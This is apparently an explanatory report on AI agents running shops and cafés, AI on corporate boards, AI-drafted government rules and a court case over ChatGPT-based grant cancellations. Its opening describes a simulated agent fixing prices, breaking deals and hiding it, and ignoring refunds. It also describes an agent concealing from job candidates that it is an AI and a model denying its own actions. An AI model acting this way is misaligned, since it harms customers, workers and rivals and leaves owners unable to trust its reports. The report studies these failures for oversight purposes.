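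Claude Opus 5 broke agreements with competitors 11 times, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and the Chinese model Kimi K3 once, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised TechCrunch's report. After breaking a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week while Kimi K3 lost out to cheaper rivals. It also set up a wholesale business on its own initiative and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It ignored customers' complaints when it should have paid refunds.

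The agents' instructions did not ask for any of this, but they did say that the model would be judged "solely" on its bank balance. A human manager with the same instruction would know that price fixing is a crime in the United States, but someone playing a computer game might fix prices without hesitation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) therefore cautions that the simulation does not prove that Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, answers that nobody has shown that models distinguish simulations from reality as reliably as people distinguish video games from real life. Days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model may be honest in a standard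 test but lie when lying is profitable.

An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have been pleased with Opus 5. To find out how it had behaved, someone had to read its emails to suppliers and rivals. Running one vending machine for a simulated year produces between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, which is a lot for an owner to read.

### Shops and cafés with human employees

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from office fridges to ordinary shops. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card and a budget of $100,000, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ran on a Claude model. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April and sold candles, snacks, books and art prints. Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, say they monitor every interaction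 and want to learn what agents can't do before other companies put agents in charge of workers.

Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two people. It also hired painters and a builder and paid them when they finished. But Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI. It withheld this when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring someone, according to Andon Labs' launch post, as summarised in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Luna told one candidate that it was an AI and had no face only after the candidate remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article.

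Early on, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale. It also failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports a first-month loss of $13,000. The shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even, by Luna's estimate, and rent takes half of that.

In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same, perhaps sooner. But according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had written a policy on lateness, then forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. Workers need to know which rules a manager will enforce, and an agent that loses track of its rules can't treat workers consistently. Luna's employees had some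 protection because Andon Labs is their legal employer. People at the company handle personnel matters and make sure that workers get paid if Luna cancels a shift.

Andon Labs says that its shops have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026), but people may still supervise them. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in the voice of the AI agent Luna, claims that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input but takes strategic doubts and broken tools to a human "Board". An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and a log of the decisions people changed would be more useful.

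A similar agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) also reports that Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes were going bad. The baristas caught these mistakes easily because they knew the kitchen and could see the deliveries. They would have had much more trouble judging whether Mona had chosen a good location or the right prices. The café attracted more business than the San Francisco shop, at least at first, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported enthusiastically on its opening weeks.

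In September, an SFGATE reporter visited Andon Market and found no customers and nothing useful for sale, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, doubts that the shop has any clear purpose beyond marketing Andon Labs. The company does benefit from the attention, but it has also published many embarrassing failures, which it would probably have left out if the shop were purely an advertisement.

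### Can a language model set strategy?

Most of these agents ran businesses that somebody else had chosen, but Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models devise their own and try to make a profit from real customers. The 15 businesses listed on one version of its results page included a service for translating documents overnight and another for printing funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Ten had sold nothing, and none had made a profit. New businesses started by people often lose money too, so judging the models fairly would require more time and a group of human founders with the same budget.

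A better-known experiment from 2024 did include people. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, by Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues at Cambridge's business school and elsewhere, described it in the *Harvard Business Review*. Each player ran a company in a computer simulation of the US car industry, choosing prices, products and investments round by round, and tried to increase the company's market value without being dismissed by a simulated board. The 344 human players included university students and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now long out of date.

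GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures. It designed attractive cars, kept costs down and built market share quickly. But the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. The simulation included sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand like the one early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and GPT-4o had pursued growth without leaving room for them. The best students had held less stock and avoided rigid commitments. The top executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally wiser about rare disasters.

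The game had other limits as a test of leadership. It supplied tidy data and a fixed list of choices, and players did not have to calm a frightened workforce or work out whether a colleague was lying. The designers also decided how often shocks arrived, and GPT-4o's strategy might have looked excellent with fewer shocks or reckless with more. Real boards do not know how many shocks are coming, so it is hard to tell good strategy from luck even years later.

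### AI systems in the boardroom

Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment fund in Hong Kong, announced in 2014 that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, and the directors agreed to consider its analysis before investing, although it was not legally a director.

The International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced an AI system called Aiden Insight in February 2024. The technology company G42 built it with Microsoft's help. Aiden Insight analyses the group's financial data, market trends and risks, and presents its findings during board meetings. Although it received attention as a new kind of board member, it is a decision support system with observer status and no vote, so the human directors make every decision.

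In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI would join its board as an independent voting member. The fund holds the state's stakes in companies such as the national railway and the uranium producer Kazatomprom. SKAI draws on the fund's internal documents, past board decisions and Kazakh law.

The announcement gave no example of a decision that SKAI had made or changed. SKAI's legal position is unclear, because Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons, so its vote may amount to a formal recommendation. To judge its influence, an outsider would need to know how it voted, how the human directors voted before and after they saw its view, and what happened when they disagreed with it. One vote rarely decides the outcome on a board of several people. A confident analysis that all the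 directors read before voting could matter much more, and Aiden Insight can supply one without having a vote.

### What Delaware law expects of directors

SKAI could not be a director of a company incorporated in Delaware, as most large US companies are. Section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The statute does not give a reason, but the rest of the law makes one fairly clear. Directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves (the duty of loyalty). Shareholders can sue a director who breaks these duties, and a court can question her about what she knew and sometimes make her pay damages. An AI system has no money to lose and no reputation to protect, and a court cannot ask, in any ordinary sense, whether it acted in good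 faith.

A Delaware company can't get round the rule that directors must be people by appointing someone who promises to vote as an AI recommends. Directors may not vote by proxy, and each must use their own judgement. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), Delaware's Court of Chancery objected to an agreement that bound directors to vote as a group had decided, because it stopped them using their own judgement. The board may delegate much of the daily management to officers, who may use AI agents, but it remains responsible for directing the business. The board must also make some decisions itself, such as approving a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it.

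Directors may still rely on advice. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also covers advice from any other person whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes to be within that person's expertise. The provision was written with accountants, lawyers and bankers in mind. An AI system is not obviously a "person", so a director who relies directly on its output may not have this protection. Her position is stronger if a finance officer used the AI, checked the result and presented it as his own report, but the protection would mean little if he only forwarded the output.

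In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known case on this point, the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had proposed the price himself. They had not seen the merger agreement or asked for a valuation. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that they had been grossly negligent and that the talk did not count as a report on which they could rely, because Van Gorkom knew too little about the terms. A board that accepted an AI system's valuation without asking about its data and assumptions would be making much the same mistake, however long the valuation was.

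After the ruling, Delaware allowed companies to adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and most large companies have one. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. A director who trusts an AI system too much is therefore unlikely to pay damages herself, so she has less legal reason to check its work than the duty of care alone would suggest.

Directors also have a duty to monitor the company, which comes from the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and was confirmed by the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter* ten years later. Directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, or if they have such a system and deliberately ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a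 deadly outbreak of listeria. Management had dealt with food safety, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about it.

If a retailer let an agent like Fable 5 negotiate with suppliers and set prices at all its branches, the directors would not need to read every email, and judges rarely hold directors liable for a business risk that turned out badly. But forming a price-fixing cartel is a crime, and Andon Labs has published evidence that such agents do it. A board with no way of hearing about the agent's dealings with competitors would be taking a legal as well as a commercial risk. The directors would also need those reports to come from a source other than the agent, since Opus 4.6 denied having sent rivals to expensive suppliers.

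### Whether boards should ask AI for strategy

Directors have good reasons to consult an AI system. Independent directors usually have other jobs and may get several hundred pages to read a few days before a meeting, most of them written by the managers they are supposed to supervise. An AI system can read all of it, compare it with last year's promises and point out a forecast that was changed without announcement. It also has no friendship with the chief executive to protect. Junior employees who think an acquisition is a mistake may keep quiet, but a director can ask an AI for the ten strongest objections and get them in a minute. The Cambridge experiment also suggests that even an old model could find profitable combinations of price and design that experienced people missed.

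Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. An AI system may have no personal loyalties, but Claudius and Cash gave in to almost anyone who asked nicely. A chief executive who wants support for a deal can keep rephrasing the question until the system gives a favourable answer. A system that reads only management's documents will also miss whatever management left out. If rival companies consult the same few models, they may get similar advice and make the same mistake. They might even settle on similar high prices without anyone proposing it.

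Strategy is harder to check because its results are slow to appear and ambiguous. A finance department can compare an agent's ledger with an accountant's, but a board can't run the company both with and without the AI's plan. Directors may therefore come to trust a system because it writes well or because the market happened to rise. Human consultants' advice is also hard to test, and companies have paid for doubtful advice from them for decades, but a client can at least ask a consultant where else they have tried the plan and call those clients.

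Boards can get much of the benefit of AI analysis with less of the risk if directors write down their own view of a proposal before reading the analysis. This would show whether it changed anyone's mind and why. Directors could also use the system mainly to look for flaws in management's plan, since spending a few minutes on a weak objection does far less harm than approving a weak plan can. They could also keep the system's forecasts and compare them with what happened a year later. Samruk-Kazyna's board is well placed to make this comparison because its AI member votes, which leaves a record of each recommendation.

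## Drafting law: the US Transportation Department and the United Arab Emirates

A company's directors can drop an AI system's bad advice at their next meeting, but a government regulation binds everyone it covers until officials change it through a formal process. In the United States, that process gives several groups of people a chance to find mistakes, and AI can now do part of the work at almost every step.

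### How a US federal regulation is made

Congress often writes a law in general terms and leaves the details to a federal agency. For example, Congress might direct the Department of Transportation to keep trucks safe, and the department would then decide how often trucking companies must inspect their brakes. The resulting regulation has the force of law.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally starts making a rule by publishing a proposal. Its engineers, economists and lawyers draft the legal text and a preamble that gives the evidence and reasons for it. To write the preamble, they have to check that the evidence supports the text and that Congress authorized the rule.

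The public then has time to comment, often 30 or 60 days. A mechanic might point out that a certain brake valve freezes in winter, which nobody at the department knew. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* explains that agencies want facts and technical information from the public, and that the law generally does not let them decide by counting opinions. When the agency publishes the final rule, it must give its reasons and answer the significant comments.

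The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. OIRA checks whether the costs exceed the benefits and whether the rule conflicts with other agencies' rules or the president's policy. People or companies harmed by a rule can also sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which usually means that it didn't justify the rule adequately.

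Repealing a rule normally takes the same steps. In 1981 the Transportation Department's road safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

Rulemaking is slow even when few people object. The Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) sets out how the department makes rules. The department proposed it in May 2025, took comments for a month and received 18, most of them favourable. It published the final version more than eleven months after the proposal.

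### The plan to draft rules with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's AI model. The report relied on department records and interviews with six employees.

According to notes of a leadership meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said it shouldn't take anyone more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA review, in 30 days. He said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

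The 30 days would not include public comments, the final rule or any lawsuit. The procedural rule from 2026 would still have needed most of its eleven months even if Gemini had written the proposal in an afternoon. The plan mainly shortens the first step, when the department's experts find out whether their evidence and reasoning are sound.

More than 100 employees attended a demonstration in December 2025. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. Even if the figure is right, it is a poor measure of the risk, which depends on which parts Gemini writes. If a proposal has 95 pages of preamble and five pages of legal text, Gemini could set every requirement by writing only those five pages.

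The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which produced a document resembling a proposed rule. But one employee recalled that it appeared to lack the binding text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. The presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". Judges read the preamble to decide whether an agency had good reasons for a rule, so a mistake there can lead a court to strike down the whole rule.

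Three people at the demonstration said the presenter was not very worried about false statements in Gemini's drafts, because staff would correct them. One employee took this to mean their job would be to proofread. Checking a safety rule properly takes much of the knowledge needed to write one, and the department now has less of that knowledge. ProPublica found that the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys. Experts quoted by Government Executive (2025) said that people who know how to use AI have also left the government.

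Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the department's Federal Transit Administration, went further at an AI conference in January. He said many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". ProPublica does not describe this prediction about AI in government as part of Zerzan's plan. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* treats the two together and concludes that AI models are "reportedly set to do the deciding". That goes beyond the evidence, since employees would still edit each draft and OIRA would still review the important ones. But if employees have too little time to disagree with a draft, Gemini will in effect have made many of the decisions.

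Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to write rules with AI at other agencies. One thought the claim was "very much a marketing thing". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the department's plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt.

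One employee said the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule. The FAA has since proposed rules on subjects including medical kits in airliners, pilots with diabetes and aircraft that carry firefighters. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists their titles and dates, but these don't show whether the AI-drafted rule is among them. The department has also proposed a rule on how airlines advertise fares, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments* (2026). It does not appear to have publicly identified any published rule as drafted by Gemini.

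The Department of Transportation slowed some of its rulemaking in April 2026 by adopting procedures that require an additional round of public comment on rules that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year. In those procedures, the department argues that it does its best work when it has "robust public input" and the best available data, which is hard to reconcile with a standard of "good enough".

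### DOGE's tool for removing regulations

An earlier plan was more ambitious. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. DOGE wanted to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. AI would find the rules to cut and draft the documents for lawyers to edit. That date has passed with no public sign of cuts close to that scale.

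Records released since then describe a tool named SweetREX after its creator, Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate who worked with DOGE. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* reports that SweetREX ran mainly on Gemini and that DOGE had used it to review more than a thousand sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. DOGE reportedly also used it to write all the deregulation documents at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

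SweetREX searched for provisions that Congress had not required. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) adds that its targets included rules that imposed costs on businesses or limited innovation. But Congress often permits a rule without requiring it. If a law required the Transportation Department to keep trucks safe but didn't mention brakes, a tool like SweetREX might mark the brake inspection rule for deletion, even though the rule would be legal and might save lives.

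HUD employees received the results in a spreadsheet, with one row per section. The instructions, quoted by FedScoop, said that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case" and that anyone who disagreed should give a reason. The guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told them to write only in the yellow cells because the system would not pick up changes elsewhere. Employees had to argue to keep a rule, but could leave the cells alone if they agreed with eliminating it or had not read the section.

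The human review that DOGE proposed is a poor way to find SweetREX's mistakes. One HUD employee said the tool had sometimes misread the law and wrongly concluded that a rule went beyond it, according to the *Post* report reproduced by Lambert in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. That employee knew the law and had time to look. DOGE proposed allowing 12 minutes of human review for each deregulatory proposal, according to an essay on the legal blog Notice & Comment. At that pace, one person would review 40 proposals in an eight-hour day, though each might require reading a regulation, the law behind it and several court decisions.

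The essay argues that an agency working like this has given up its duty to deliberate, and that a court might regard its stated reasons as "contrived" to support a decision it had already made. This seems a better objection than the common complaint that AI is a "black box", meaning that nobody can tell which factors led to its answer. Judges can't see into an official's mind either, and the Center for Progressive Reform concedes that courts have long reviewed human decisions by looking at the written record. If an official has checked the reasons and they are sound, it may not matter much who drafted them, but better drafting won't help an agency that presumed from the start that each rule should go.

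It is unclear whether SweetREX has changed any regulation. FedScoop's source could not tell from the HUD documents whether the department had written or rescinded a rule on the tool's advice. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, has sued for records about SweetREX because agencies did not supply the information it requested.

### When AI writes the comments, sorts them and drafts the reply

Agencies received too many comments to read comfortably long before language models existed. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, a regulation professor, recalls that contractors used to photocopy the comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. He thinks software now does the sorting quickly and rather effectively.

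The newer tools also classify commenters' opinions. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to decide whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). The Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. But an agency needs true information from the public, such as the mechanic's comment about the frozen valve, which would matter just as much if she supported the proposal. A count of supporters and opponents is easy to produce and put in a briefing, but it doesn't provide that information.

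People who want to influence an agency can use AI too. When Southern California's air pollution authority considered fees on gas furnaces and water heaters in 2025, it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing letters. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* article carried by Government Technology, reports that the authority's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, three knew nothing about the messages. The board rejected the fees seven to five.

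The article's evidence does not fully support its headline. Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and nobody outside the campaign knows what the AI wrote. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the fees, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Still, agenda items at the authority usually attract fewer than half a dozen comments, and insiders thought the large number of emails had almost certainly influenced the vote.

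The problem gets worse when agencies and commenters both use AI. Suppose the Transportation Department proposes less frequent brake inspections and receives 20,010 comments. An advocacy firm used AI to write 20,000 of them, all praising the savings in different words. The other ten come from mechanics and engineers with new facts about brake failures. Software that sorts 99.9% of comments correctly would misplace about 20, and all ten useful comments could be among them.

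A second AI system then drafts the reply from the summary. The reply covers savings and safety in general terms but omits the frozen valve. An official who compares the reply with the summary will find that they agree, just as the law firm's list of advances agreed with its ledger. To find the error, she would have to read the comments themselves.

The public might not notice either. In a hypothetical from another essay on Notice & Comment, HUD uses AI throughout a rulemaking, and the process could look more responsive than usual because the proposal is detailed and more people get individual replies. Before AI, a long, specific reply was reasonable evidence that somebody had read the comment, because writing one took effort.

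Courts have some power over this. The federal appeals court in Washington has said that an agency may break the law by relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments, and the same reasoning should apply to summaries written by AI. But a commenter has to discover the omission and sue. Student Defense, a group that represents students, sued the Education Department for records of its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments (Student Defense, 2025). It sued again in 2026 because the department had not responded to newer requests (Student Defense, 2026).

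Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, suggests two practical ways to test AI summaries of public comments in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). An agency could have AI summarise the comments on an old rule and compare the result with the analysis its own staff made at the time. It could also check whether the AI's summary of comments on a new rule includes the ones the agency knows are important. These tests take much less work than rereading everything. But Ascher thinks that if an agency can only check the summaries by redoing the work, it may have to do without them.

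### The United Arab Emirates: map, track and amend

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to use AI on its whole body of law. In April 2025, its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office and an AI system to support it. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* describes a central map of all national legislation, daily tracking of how laws affect people and the economy, and suggestions for updating them. *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* (Al Ahdal, 2025) calls this an iterative cycle because the effects of each amendment inform the next proposal.

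Suppose a federal law gives café owners 30 days to renew a food licence, while a rule in one of the emirates gives them 15. The system maps both and flags the conflict. It then finds that cafés in that emirate pay more fines for late renewal, proposes 30 days everywhere and drafts the amendment. If officials adopt it, the system checks whether the fines fall.

Officials can easily verify the first step by reading two provisions. The tracking is harder to check, since fines might fall because the amendment worked or because inspectors were busy elsewhere. Someone also has to choose what to measure, which is a political decision even if it looks technical. A system that counts fines and new cafés will show the benefits of a longer deadline within weeks, but may never link it to a few more cases of food poisoning.

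The government published a white paper on the system at Davos in January 2026. The Cabinet's General Secretariat developed the paper with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a G42 company, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). G42 also built Aiden Insight, the AI observer on the Abu Dhabi board, so the white paper is partly the work of companies that sell such services.

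The white paper makes AI an assistant and leaves final authority with people, according to Nandkeolyar's *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*. AI may draft legislation for review, within limits that people set. The paper calls this arrangement "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026). Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, has promised "full human oversight and accountability" in a statement that the UAE Cabinet published as *Maryam Al Hammadi*.

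On paper, UAE officials review the system's drafts. To judge whether this review works, an outsider would need to know how many drafts each official handles, how long they spend on each and how often they reject one. Outsiders have less power to demand these figures than in the United States. The emirates' rulers appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, which can debate federal bills and recommend changes but cannot block them. Most of the checking therefore has to happen inside the government that runs the system.

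BABL AI's *UAE Launches World’s First AI-Powered Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* says that the system is meant to cut the time needed to draft legislation by "up to 70 percent". This figure, which often appears in reports about the UAE, is a target, not a measured result. It refers to drafting time, not to the share of laws that AI will write or the total time a law takes to pass. If drafting takes four months of a twelve-month process, a 70% cut saves 2.8 months, or about 23% of the total. The white paper puts clear and coherent legislation ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

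### Porto Alegre's unannounced experiment

Human approval is a weaker check if the people who approve a law don't know that AI wrote it. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, wanted to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT drafted the ordinance from his 49-word request. He submitted the draft to the 36-member council without saying where it came from, the Associated Press reported. The council passed it unanimously that October, and Rosário revealed its origin only after it became law in November. He said the council might not even have voted on the proposal if he had told them.

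The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent, and later accepted that it would become a trend. No one seems to have found a serious fault in the ordinance. It was short, its purpose was popular, and councillors could judge for themselves whether victims of theft should pay for a new meter. Legislators also often vote on texts that aides or lobbyists wrote.

Even so, because the councillors didn't know that a chatbot had written the draft, they had less idea which mistakes to look for. A reader might check a colleague's draft for a hidden favour to somebody, and a chatbot's for a reference to a law that doesn't exist or a condition that nobody requested. This would matter much more in a 100-page regulation about gas pipelines than it did for water meters.

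### What supporters claim and what the evidence supports

Supporters of AI drafting expect it to save time, make laws more consistent and find conflicts between them. The National Academy of Public Administration argues that it could reduce duplication between rules and help people find the parts of a proposal that affect them, so that they write more useful comments. Companies already sell such tools. FiscalNote, for example, markets one that tracks bills, helps to draft legislation and predicts whether a bill will pass, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

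Finding conflicts is probably the most promising use. A wrong cross-reference is tedious to find in thousands of pages but easy to confirm once software has flagged it. A false alarm takes only a few minutes to dismiss. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, recommended in 2023 that agencies consider using AI to find outdated rules, typing errors and incorrect references. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes this recommendation but opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry's objection is weakest for this kind of error-finding, because someone can check each result separately.

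A claim that no conflict exists is much harder to check. Ascher similarly argues that a lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one court ruling, but can hardly verify an AI system's assurance that the rule fits every ruling without redoing the research. The UAE could test its map by planting known contradictions in a copy of its laws and counting how many the system finds.

AI saves time on the first draft, but whether it saves time overall depends on the checking. Skerry argues that verifying every source and looking for missing ones would probably take longer than having experts write the rule from the start. She offers no measurements, and her estimate seems too pessimistic for routine rules and the duller parts of a preamble. But neither the Transportation Department nor DOGE has published a comparison showing otherwise. A fair comparison would count the 20 minutes spent drafting with Gemini,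 the hours spent on corrections, and the rules that courts later sent back.

The agency remains legally responsible for a rule no matter who or what drafted it. A court can send a poorly reasoned rule back to the agency, but only if someone sues, and the judgment may come years after the rule takes effect. People injured in the meantime because of a bad safety rule can rarely win damages, since the federal law that allows claims against the government excludes most policy decisions. Officials who approved the draft in 12 minutes would probably pay no damages either. US judges have nevertheless begun to rule on who is responsible for an AI system's output, in cases about humanities grants and teen-pregnancy programmes.

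## Two US court rulings on who answers for an AI's output

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and museums, worth over $100 million, partly based on one-line answers from ChatGPT. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for them in May 2026. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* traces in unusual detail how an AI system's output became a government decision.

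### From a grant description to a cancellation letter

Normally, outside experts review an NEH grant application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens gives advice, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancelled grants. The ones he described involved people who had broken the terms.

In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before.

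Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it.

Almost any humanities project relates to culture or identity, so the words "at all" in the question made a yes likely. A whaling museum had promised an "inclusive" exhibition around a whale skeleton, and ChatGPT answered that this was in line with DEI principles. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a history of how plastics companies influenced building codes. Its explanation for the plastics project was a summary of the description with "#DEI" at the end.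 McMahon suggests ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted to hear. That is possible, but such a broad question could have produced these answers anyway, especially because the verdict had to come before the reasons.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a list that had a column headed "DEI Rationale". DOGE's cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archives such as George Washington's papers. Fox then sent the letters from an email address outside the NEH, over the typed signature of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. One version told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had failed to comply with their grant terms. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and nobody had checked whether each grantee had complied.

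### Who could have stopped the cancellations

Several people could have noticed that a whale skeleton has little to do with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh could have kept any grant. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at each grant's description and size, and whether any money was left. When a lawyer asked whether they had read the applications, he answered, "We did not." Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant he had kept because he disagreed with an answer.

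McDonald had the legal authority to decide, and he knew the agency's work. He saw the list, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" to finish. Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

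Under oath, McDonald said he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. He also agreed that several of ChatGPT's rationales made no sense. The NEH's staff knew the projects much better than DOGE did, but had no say at this stage. Brett Bobley, the chief information officer, who had helped compile the first spreadsheet, told one grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening."

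People unfamiliar with the grants made the decisions, and those who knew the grants had no authority to decide. McDonald could still have refused to let DOGE use his name. That might not have saved any projects, but the grantees would have known from the start who was cancelling their grants.

### Why ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's own

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials chose which projects to cancel by the viewpoint the projects seemed to express. They also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Finally, DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants, because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chair.

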